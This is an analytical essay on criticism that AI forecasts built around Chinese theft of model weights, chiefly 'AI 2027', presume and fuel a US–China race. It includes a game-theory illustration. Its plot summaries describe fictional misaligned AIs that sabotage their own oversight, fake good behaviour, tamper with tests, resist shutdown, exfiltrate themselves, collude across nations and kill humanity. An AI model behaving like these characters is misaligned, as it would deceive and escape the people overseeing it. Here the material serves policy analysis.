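# The criticism that AI scenarios built on Chinese model theft entrench a US–China race

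## What the scenarios say about Chinese theft

In several widely read forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), Chinese spies and hackers steal a leading American AI model, and the theft narrows what American leaders feel able to do afterwards. Critics argue that these stories take a hostile contest between the United States and China for granted, encourage hawkish policy and draw attention away from cooperation. The scenario authors reply that they set out to forecast and to warn.

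Most of the argument concerns *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story about the arrival of AI that surpasses humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, released the story on April 3, 2025. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2026, the nonprofit called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

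### The vocabulary

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers spend enormous sums on computing to produce them, but anyone with a copy of the resulting file can run the model. Weights are separate from algorithmic secrets, the methods a company uses to build and train its models, many of which an employee could pass on in conversation. A theft-centred scenario is a narrative forecast or policy scenario in which the illicit copying of a leading model or its capabilities is a turning point.

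Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In *AI 2027* it arrives within a year, because AI systems take over the work of AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues track the speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 3, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as its researchers would make in three months without AI. This speedup also explains why a foreign government would want a model's weights so badly, since it could use the stolen model to help develop the next one.

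Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad, here mainly to China. Developers need these chips for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. American policy aims to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race. The AI company Anthropic begins the summary of its two scenarios for 2028 by claiming that democracies must lead.

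### From "China Wakes Up" to the vote on Agent-4

*AI 2027* uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the American leader and DeepCent the Chinese one. OpenBrain names its successive models Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on, and its managers see themselves from the start as being in two races, one against DeepCent and one against American competitors.

Theft first comes up in the story in early 2026, before anyone attempts it. OpenBrain's executives work out that if China had Agent-1's weights, Chinese research would speed up by nearly 50 percent. OpenBrain's security is typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 staff. It is working on defences against insiders and the best criminal groups, but is still far from being able to stop a determined state.

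The chapter for mid-2026 is titled "China Wakes Up". Export controls and a lack of government support have left Chinese developers short of resources. China holds about 12 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute, obtained through smuggling, purchases of older chips and domestic production about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), who has long preferred manufacturing to software, gives way to Party hawks, commits to a national AI effort and begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. More than 80 percent of new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone, a new secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Other Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from.

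None of this closes the gap in algorithms, because DeepCent has weaker models to help with its research. Chinese intelligence agencies therefore step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

They wait. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, and decides to keep it in-house. A small circle of staff and a few dozen American officials know what it can do; so do the Chinese spies inside the company. In February OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, whose officials take most interest in its use for cyberwarfare. The President declines to nationalise the company and adds security requirements to its defence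 contract. These come too late. Chinese leaders order the theft, an AI system monitoring the company's network traffic flags it, and the White House soon recognises the work of a state. (Russian intelligence tries to steal the model too and fails.)

The United States responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because 40 percent of China's AI compute is now in the hardened zone at Tianwan. Both governments reposition military forces around Taiwan. In the scenario, the theft "heightens the sense of an ongoing arms race", and from then on the characters in Washington treat the race as a given in their planning.

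By August 2027 OpenBrain's AI systems are doing most of its research, and White House officials believe that they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. They tighten export controls again and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They also prepare to seize the data centres of trailing American companies for OpenBrain's use, and ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

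Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty for AI. They ask whether the two countries could halt research if evidence of dangerous AI turned up, and how anyone would monitor the halt. They note that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but officials prefer trying to extend America's lead unilaterally. In China, DeepCent has adapted the stolen Agent-2, but its research moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of compute. China has 10 percent of the world's compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent and American companies together have 70 percent. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, and doves propose trying harder to steal the weights again. Fear of losing also gives the Chinese leadership an interest in arms control, but its overtures to American diplomats "lead nowhere".

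The website version of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives those overtures a single sentence. It is so brief that it can be read either as dismissing diplomacy so that the plot can proceed or as showing American officials making a mistake that later harms everyone.

DeepCent is now two months behind. AI 2027 says in its summary that the theft worsens the competitive pressure by narrowing the American lead. At a steady multiplier of 25, OpenBrain's figure for August, two months produce about as much algorithmic progress as four years of unaided research. Chinese leaders therefore see a gap that could leave them militarily helpless, while Americans see a rival close enough to overtake them if they stop.

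In September, that second perception decides an argument about safety. OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which outperforms any human at AI research and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging work that might expose it, and they ask the company to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. Executives reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so pausing alone could hand China the lead "and with it, control over the future".

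A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times* in October. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The American government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide what happens to Agent-4. Those who want to carry on repeat to the committee the two-month argument that a slowdown would lose the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. They regard both as extreme and unlikely. The committee then votes, and the reader chooses the result.

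### The race ending

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The model designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal only to Agent-4, and which OpenBrain deploys. By November 2027 DeepCent has slipped to three months behind. The General Secretary wants a mutual slowdown because he understands that sufficiently advanced AI would let the United States bring down his government, and because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their arguments about misalignment. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he agrees to continue the race.

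During 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to develop terrifying new weapons, and DeepCent's AI makes the same case in Beijing about the United States. Commanders who had been reluctant to take humans out of the loop set their doubts aside. Both countries open special economic zones where robots build factories, weapons and more robots. The Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two systems collude against the humans on both sides.

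In 2029, the two governments agree to a treaty that ends the arms build-up and replaces both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace the chips that run Agent-5, and China follows a similar procedure. But the two AIs proposed the plan, and Consensus-1 serves them. In mid-2030, while relations between the countries are better than ever, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors.

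### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down, and the company rebuilds from a less capable model whose reasoning humans can read. The slowdown is confined to this one American company, which loses its lead as a result. To make up for this, the President shuts down the advanced projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American competitors and sells OpenBrain most of their compute. The merged project holds half the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent.

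The chapter for December 2027 covers a possible deal between the United States and China. Chinese leaders fear that the compute gap will become unbridgeable. They want a mutual slowdown and are considering war if they cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a merged international project and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. Both countries have already been developing technology to enforce a deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the main obstacle as political. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technology to guarantee the other's honesty. The two governments take no action on a deal, and the United States tightens export controls again.

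By February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, an AI that can advise the President on strategy. It presents three options: hold back and let China pull ahead, race for an advantage large enough to crush China, or strike a compromise that gives each side most of what it wants without risking war. The President picks the second, under the slogan "We win, they lose". By then DeepCent's researchers suspect that their own model is misaligned, but they see no way to slow down without falling further behind, and the Party settles for a quick fix that does not work.

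At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that the newest Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is probably faking its good behaviour. They offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights. Chinese leaders suspect a ruse and refuse, but agree to run American-designed tests themselves. DeepCent-2 passes, and the Americans suspect that it tampered with the tests.

The breakthrough comes a month later, when DeepCent-2 secretly approaches the American system, now Safer-4, and offers to betray its government. The two AIs divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to the American side. DeepCent-2 will accept the overthrow of the Chinese state in exchange for a few percent more. The AIs then write a second treaty for the public, which gives both nations nearly everything they want. They also design a joint AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements. Safer-4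 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the public treaty.

Crowds in both countries welcome the treaty, and the threat of war recedes as each side gradually replaces its chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, and then elections. Countries later join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is clearly under American control.

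The two branches thus treat China very differently, but in neither do the two governments negotiate an agreement themselves and then keep it. In the first, American leaders refuse concessions from a frightened China, and both nations are destroyed under a sham peace. In the second, the United States wins, and the treaty that prevents war also hides the plan to replace the Chinese government. The authors note that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, though they do prefer slowing down to racing.

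### Theft before and after *AI 2027*

Aschenbrenner described the same chain of events a year earlier. He released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, on June 4, 2024, as Kannegieter noted in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). He predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as humans, by 2027. In the security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he describes a model as "a large file of numbers on a server" that an adversary could steal to match trillions of dollars of investment.

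The scenario that most worries Leopold Aschenbrenner is a theft just before an intelligence explosion, when AI begins to improve AI very quickly. Even if China had been far behind, it could use the stolen model to automate its own research and eliminate the American lead. He says this would lead to an "existential race" in which Chinese developers would skip safety precautions to gain a decisive military advantage, and American developers would have to hurry as well to avoid Chinese domination. In his view, a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months leaves none. *AI 2027* depicts the second case almost exactly, including the two-month lead.

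Aschenbrenner worried at least as much about algorithmic secrets as about model weights. He thought stealing those secrets could be worth as much to China as a tenfold larger computing cluster, and would matter more than export controls on chips. He judged that the CCP had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI and that its espionage would intensify once it did, which anticipated the "waking up" in *AI 2027*. Unlike *AI 2027*, his essay openly advocates a crash security programme with government help. It compares the situation to the physicists' decision to keep fission research from the Nazis.

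The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) again includes Chinese theft, which happens twice. The scenario keeps the 2027 calendar but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each a month behind it, and has Agent-4 resist being shut down. DeepCent starts more than six months behind. Early in 2027, Chinese hackers again steal Agent-2, in an operation the scenario describes as successful but not subtle, and DeepCent turns it into its own model, Deep-1. The White House again posts military and intelligence staff to the companies.

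Agent-4 arranges the second theft, in October. It expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment and wants computing power, an ally and an alibi. It helps to run OpenBrain's cybersecurity and knows that Chinese attempts to steal the weights are common, so it lets the next one succeed and hides the evidence. The hackers do not know that they had help. Inside DeepCent, Agent-4 and Deep-1 work together without the Chinese staff knowing, so the theft that the Chinese government ordered also harms that government.

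American leaders are more cautious here than in *AI 2027*. When tests suggest that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, the President orders it shut down. The government seriously considers, for the first time, a pause that would also bind China, and funds the technology needed to verify one. Within weeks, however, American intelligence learns that DeepCent has a far better model than it had two months before. Officials don't know about the second theft, only that the United States has fallen behind, so the President forces most of OpenBrain's compute into a rival company to catch up. Agent-4, still at large, spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* on the discussion forum LessWrong describes a treaty at the end of the story, under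 which a ruling superintelligence, again called Consensus-1, caps the share of space's resources that each AI may use and leaves the rest to humans.

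## The objection that theft plots assume a race and help to cause one

In both *AI 2027* and its 2026 successor, a Chinese theft pushes American leaders to hurry. Critics object to this on three grounds. The first is that the scenarios portray China as a follower that has to steal, and so assume that there is a race. The second is that a thriller about China crowds out the warning about misaligned AI. The third, which goes furthest, is that such stories make each government less confident that the other would show restraint, and so help to start the race they describe.

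Readers can check a scenario's text for presumption. Displacement and self-fulfilment are much harder to establish, because displacement depends on what readers take away from the scenario and self-fulfilment depends on what the US and Chinese governments want and believe.

### China as the follower that must steal

In the "China Wakes Up" chapter, Kokotajlo and colleagues give China a goal (catching up in AI), a handicap (too few chips) and a way around it (theft). Most of what China does later follows from these premises. A reader who accepts the chapter never has to consider that China might prefer to spread ordinary AI through its industries and have no pressing need for OpenBrain's weights.

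The authors' method makes this early choice matter more. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms says they went step by step, imagining the most plausible next event. (The institute is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence; Harms speaks only for himself.) Each chapter therefore takes the previous one as given. If the authors misjudged what China's leaders would want in mid-2026, the mistake carries through to the theft, the two-month gap and the committee's vote.

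Harms doubts several of these steps. He thinks societies seldom "wake up" as the chapter title suggests, and that opinion usually shifts gradually. Even the release of ChatGPT left most people believing only that AI was probably important. He sees China as a fast follower that will match Western infrastructure and accept being a little behind for now. He is not convinced that Chinese leaders and researchers are falling further behind or feel that they are. He also doubts that China would use up its intelligence operatives on stealing Agent-2's weights by February 2027, when the same spies could bring home algorithmic improvements. In his version, several months of centralised research could put China level with the United States or ahead of it by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for scarcer chips.

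This removes the backward China and the theft but leaves the race. Harms expects fiercer competition than Kokotajlo and colleagues do, and a more frightening China. He thinks American intelligence might detect China nationalising its AI companies, and that this would provoke much the same reaction in Washington as the theft does in the story. He therefore considers the theft unimportant to the overall plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a weak China that must steal, but if Harms is right, a strong China that steals less would still lead to a race.

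A critic who wants to challenge the race itself therefore has to dispute that China's goal is AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk and governance, does this in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. He contrasts China's long-term developmental priorities with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. According to the account in The Wire China, American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the spectre of Chinese AGI as their justification.

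At the start of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers think they are racing American competitors as well as DeepCent, but the American competitors matter less and less as the story goes on. Harms also objects to this, because he thinks the leading American companies are close together and will stay close. A story built on their rivalry could have kept the pressure to hurry without a Chinese theft.

Calling the contest a "race" also implies that someone will cross a finish line first. Two people could share that assumption and still dispute who is ahead.

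A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that no such line exists and that military AI is a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint. AI knowledge also leaks, and competitors copy it quickly, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Leaks make a theft more believable but less decisive, because the thief may get much of what it wants without the theft. Kokotajlo and colleagues can answer that a short lead becomes decisive once AI automates AI research. That answer depends on their forecast of a very fast speedup, so a reader who rejects the forecast has no reason to treat the theft as a turning point.

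Lindsay (2025), a scholar of cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, rejects the forecast in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay published with Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, and compares predictions of its arrival to religious prophecies of the end times. In his view, extrapolations like those in *AI 2027* look precise but depend on dubious assumptions. He does not discuss the theft, but he quotes the passage in which American officials believe they must keep building more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China, and treats it as a concise statement of fears widespread among defence intellectuals.

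If Lindsay is right, there is no prize and so no real race. But he dismisses the danger of misaligned AI along with the danger of Chinese victory, and most of the other critics still want to warn about misalignment. His near-zero estimate is also extreme, and he admits that a short essay cannot fully address the questions about intelligence and judgement behind it.

A critic who writes as SE Gyges argues that *AI 2027* presumes a race in the way it assigns good and bad AI to the two countries. Chinese models are always misaligned, and only an American model ever turns out well. Gyges argues that this makes worrying about safety the same as worrying about whether America wins. Gyges is right about the models, since DeepCent's AI betrays its makers in both endings. But the conclusion fits only the slowdown ending. In the race ending, the United States is ahead, and an American AI arranges the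 killing of almost everyone.

In AI 2027, the United States also contributes to the conflict. It sabotages DeepCent and, in the race ending, turns down a treaty that China wants.

Still, blaming both governments equally does not answer the objection that the scenario presumes a race, because it still shows them competing for the same thing. The critics are right on that narrower point. AI 2027 assumes that China's leaders will come to want what OpenBrain has. That assumption may prove true, but the story is not evidence for it.

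### The thriller and the warning

Gyges objects to how people have received the scenario, and leaves open whether it was meant to recommend a race. Gyges argues that because a contest with a Chinese company drives the plot, readers take it as a cautionary tale about competing with China rather than a warning about building AI unsafely. In Gyges's view, only people already committed to AI safety would see safety as the main point. Gyges partly blames the rewriting that made the scenario more entertaining.

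*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into doctrines, two of which matter here. According to the dominance doctrine, the first country to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over the rest and keeps its AI under control. According to the extinction doctrine, humans lose control of superintelligence no matter who builds it. Some people who hold the extinction doctrine also accept that superpowers will compete, and argue that this makes disaster more likely because rivals cut corners on safety.

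*AI 2027* combines the two. Its officials act on the dominance doctrine, and the race ending shows them to be wrong. The warning works only if readers follow the officials' reasoning and then see it fail. A reader who accepts the reasoning but dismisses the ending as science fiction is left with an argument for hurrying.

Gyges's main example of this is a single reader, Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the scenario and wondered whether China would pause if America did. Harms offers partial support. He opens his piece by complaining that people who write about *AI 2027* bury its most important claim, a strong chance that everyone will be effectively dead within six years, but he does not say that they focus on China instead. His own reading also fits Gyges's account, since he went straight to the extinction warning and works at an institute that was already worried about extinction.

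Other readers distinguished predicting a race from endorsing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against a race in *Against racing to AGI*, but describe the scenario as predicting one without endorsing it. Lindsay, who has no sympathy for forecasts of superintelligence, still reports that the race ending finishes with human extinction. These readers are specialists, so their responses tell us little about how a busy official would read the scenario. Gyges offers an anecdote and a plausible reading of the prose. A proper test would ask officials and members of the public what they feared most before and after reading the scenario, and whether they would support a pause.

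The race also serves the plot, because DeepCent's closeness gives OpenBrain's executives their reason to keep using Agent-4. Without pressure like this, AI 2027 would have to explain why intelligent people ignore evidence of danger. A defender of the scenario made a related point to Gyges, arguing that the important question is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, and that DeepCent would probably build a misaligned one even if every American company disappeared.

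Commercial rivalry could have created the same pressure, however. The AI Futures Project's 2026 successor scenario puts two American companies a month behind OpenBrain, which would give managers enough reason to hurry, yet it keeps the Chinese theft. That choice doesn't prove displacement, but it weakens the defence that the warning needed a Chinese thief.

Gyges thinks the thriller also distorts the remedy. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes over its American competitors' compute, which Gyges reads as close to a business plan for the leading company. Gyges also considers the ending's demand that managers listen somewhat more to their safety staff very weak. AI 2027 does not recommend this ending, but it is the only one in which most people survive, and it involves an American victory.

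### A prophecy that helps to fulfil itself

People were worried about race rhetoric before any of these scenarios were written. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. The dangers they named included incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also considered how researchers could respond, and how describing AI development differently might encourage collaboration.

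Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted that the race rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and states such as China announced ambitions for global leadership.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that the story of a US–China contest for supremacy began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He argues that nobody can race alone, and that the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. In those versions, AI will speed up AI research and, past some point, the leader will be able to keep its lead indefinitely. He accepts that such a point may exist but denies that China is already racing towards it.

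This combination explains the word "dangerous". If superintelligence could give someone a lasting advantage, describing AI as too powerful for a rival to possess gives every government a reason to put speed ahead of safety. If no such advantage were possible, a mistaken belief in a race would waste little more than money. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer by one of his co-authors, concludes that the fiction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

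Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that officials can agree on policy while disagreeing completely about the stakes. Some will support racing because they expect superintelligence. Others will think superintelligence is a fantasy but support many of the same measures because AI is an important ordinary technology in a tense period. He doubts that such disagreement can produce stable agreements, or even stable deterrence, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held wildly different ideas of what the weapons could do.

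Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the most developed version of the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three risks are that the United States could lose a race, that a race could lead to war, and that humans could lose control of the AI that wins it. They argue that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. At present, they argue, only Washington seems to be spreading that narrative.

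Critics describe a familiar problem in international relations, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety alarm another. AI makes the problem worse because nobody can count it like missiles or aircraft. Two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and each may fear that an intelligence explosion is about to give the other a decisive advantage. Once they start racing, they have less time for safety research and more reason to keep secrets, and the least cautious participant may end up deciding what happens to everyone.

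Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy American lead would leave room for safety. That argument assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, and then either persuade China to accept American terms or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety.

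Some of the evidence in their paper counts against the argument. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and they conclude that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. If years of race talk have not produced a consistent race policy in the country where such talk is most prominent, it may influence events less than the argument implies.

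The literature is also less independent than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, wrote the later chapter, and worked on the research behind the Transformer article. Rendall and colleagues rely on him for the claim that people associated with the United States built and promoted the narrative. Two of those three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

These authors mostly criticize companies, officials and openly competitive essays such as Aschenbrenner's. Rendall and colleagues list the AI Futures Project's 2026 plan among the proposals for international restrictions. Anyone who extends their argument to *AI 2027* has to show that a warning about a race affects governments the same way as a call to win one.

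### Securitisation and who gains from it

Securitisation theory gives a more specific account of the harm. To securitise an issue is to present it as a security threat, so that exceptional measures seem justified. The theory's main claim is that an issue becomes a security issue only when people describe it as one. They have some choice about which parts of the issue to include in that description.

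In early 2025, a student of international relations applied this idea to AI in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay criticises "AGI realism", a position associated with Aschenbrenner, which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. It accepts that some securitisation of AI is probably irreversible, but argues that AGI realists treat every advance as an equal threat and that this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that prepares for total war signals hostile intentions, and heavy-handed rhetoric may push China to develop AI independently and less safely.

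The essay proposes being more selective, using nuclear weapons as an example. Governments distinguish strategic weapons, which could cripple an enemy's ability to fight, from tactical ones for battlefield use, and the writer argues that this has helped governments control them. AI policy could likewise concentrate on the rapid acceleration of capabilities, the unrestricted release of powerful models and the connection of AI to weapons. The writer thought that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Americans paid too much attention to the company's nationality and too little to the dangers of releasing powerful models openly. The essay also holds that export controls and cooperation can coexist.

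Theft is an awkward case for this approach because guarding a file of weights is a very narrow security measure, and it works against criminals and Russian spies as well as Chinese ones. In *AI 2027*, however, the response grows from guarding the weights into a military confrontation, and the critics' strongest point is about that escalation. A government can respond to a stolen model by securing the next one, without concluding that it must build the next one faster.

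Lindsay applies the idea of securitisation to money and influence. He argues that defence contractors and military purchasing offices benefit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory, and that AI companies benefit from both the hopes and the fears about AGI. He compares this with cybersecurity, where commentators exaggerate catastrophic cyberwar and neglect everyday espionage. The comparison fits the theft plot awkwardly, because espionage is the danger Lindsay thinks people underrate, and the scenario writers make it the first step towards a catastrophe.

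*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that states should minimise rules on domestic developers because beating an adversary matters most. It argues that the arms-race narrative limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle. The Cairo Review likewise holds that American competition with China has slowed work on an international framework for safe AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also finds arms-race rhetoric among officials and companies in both China and the United States, which casts doubt on the claim that only Washington spreads it.

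These interests suggest that some people will willingly use race stories, whatever the writers intended. They do not show that any forecast is false, because a contractor may profit from a real danger.

### When a change in belief starts a race

Game theory can show when assuming a race would help to cause one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that many people may be building AI very fast even if going fast is not their best selfish choice. The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination before trying it.

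In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it doubts that the other will hold back. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for the real United States or China. They show what one country gets from each combination of choices, with higher numbers being better, and the rival faces the same payoffs.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
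| **This country races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back yields 4*p* on average, because it earns 4 if the rival also holds back and nothing otherwise. Racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

Suppose a government first believes there is a 0.75 chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back has an expected value of 3 and racing 2.75, so the government holds back. Its officials then read a persuasive story in which the rival steals a model and races ahead, and they lower their estimate to 0.6. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the government races even though the rival has done nothing new.

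If the rival makes the same calculation, or sees the first government racing and responds, both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Each can then point to the other's behaviour as proof that the story was right. Officials don't have to believe the story themselves, as long as they think the other side believes it and will act accordingly.

In this example, the objection works only if the story reaches a government just above the 2/3 threshold and moves its beliefs far enough to cross it. A fall from 0.75 to 0.6 crosses the threshold, but an equally large fall from 0.95 to 0.8 changes nothing. A government that began at 0.5 would have raced anyway. Rendall and colleagues argue from theory and past arms races and do not measure a shift of this kind.

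Stories can change the payoffs as well as the probabilities. A vivid account of losing to China might lead officials to value holding back alone at −2 instead of 0. The threshold then rises from 2/3 to 0.8, and a government with an unchanged estimate of 0.75 starts to race. A convincing warning about misalignment has the opposite effect. If it leads officials to value racing at only 1, whether or not the rival also races, holding back becomes the better choice once *p* reaches 1/4, and even a government with the gloomier estimate of 0.6 holds back.

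*AI 2027* contains some material that would make restraint harder and some that would make it easier, so its overall effect depends on which part readers believe. If Gyges is right that the thriller distracts readers from the warning, the scenario makes racing more likely. If readers take the race ending seriously, the scenario could make restraint easier even while lowering their trust in China.

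The prospect of theft can discourage racing as well as encourage it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think espionage could make any lead short-lived. A lead that a rival can steal is worth less. If this lowers the value of racing alone from 3 to 2.5, the threshold falls to about 0.57, and a government with an estimate of 0.6 holds back after all. A story about theft could therefore persuade a careful reader that racing is futile, although the American leaders in *AI 2027* draw the opposite lesson.

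The objection fails altogether in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The example becomes one if the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Racing then yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. A government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so lowering its confidence from 0.75 to 0.6 makes no difference.

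Writers on AI disagree about which model from game theory fits the race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, with "prisoner's dilemma" in its title. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead proposes in its subtitle that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Which model fits depends on how much leaders value winning alone and how likely they think the winner is to lose control.

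*AI 2027* depicts both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2027, OpenBrain's executives refuse to pause because DeepCent would carry on without them, as in an assurance game. By November, in the race ending, China wants a treaty, but OpenBrain's leaders object because they are winning. They now prefer victory to mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so a more reassuring story about China would not have changed their minds. A convincing demonstration that Agent-4 was misaligned might have done so, because it would have made winning less valuable.

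## The authors' reply that they are warning, not recommending

Kokotajlo and his colleagues denied that they were promoting a race before anyone had accused them of it. In the introduction to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project writes that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. In a more emphatic footnote, they write that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, that they themselves are not doing this, and that they hope the events they depict never happen.

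A commenter raised this footnote with Gyges in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* and pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. Gyges replied that a person who leaves a company over one serious disagreement may still share most of its assumptions. The footnote is good evidence of what the authors intended, but not of whether they absorbed a picture of rivalry with China from the industry they were writing about.

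The authors have since also defended themselves by pointing out that racing leads to disaster in their story, and by publishing a plan in July 2026 built on a US–China agreement.

### How the team built the forecast

The team wrote the scenario in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that draft and started over. The authors say they were not aiming for a particular ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, and later added the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

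About 25 tabletop exercises informed the work. Participants in such exercises play governments and companies responding to unfolding events. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of AI governance experts and dozens of technical experts. The authors call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They think it is still worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to simulate a war over Taiwan.

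Few predictions about AI get this much work, and one of the authors had done well with an earlier scenario. Written in August 2021, it anticipated training runs costing $100 million and sweeping export controls on AI chips, which became an important turn in relations between the US and China.

The method is weaker on Chinese intentions. A tabletop exercise shows what the players would do if they were running China, which may not be what China's leaders would do. The authors also say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The theft takes place after that, in February 2027. "China Wakes Up" falls within the better-grounded period, but trends in computing power cannot show whether the General Secretary will nationalise AI research.

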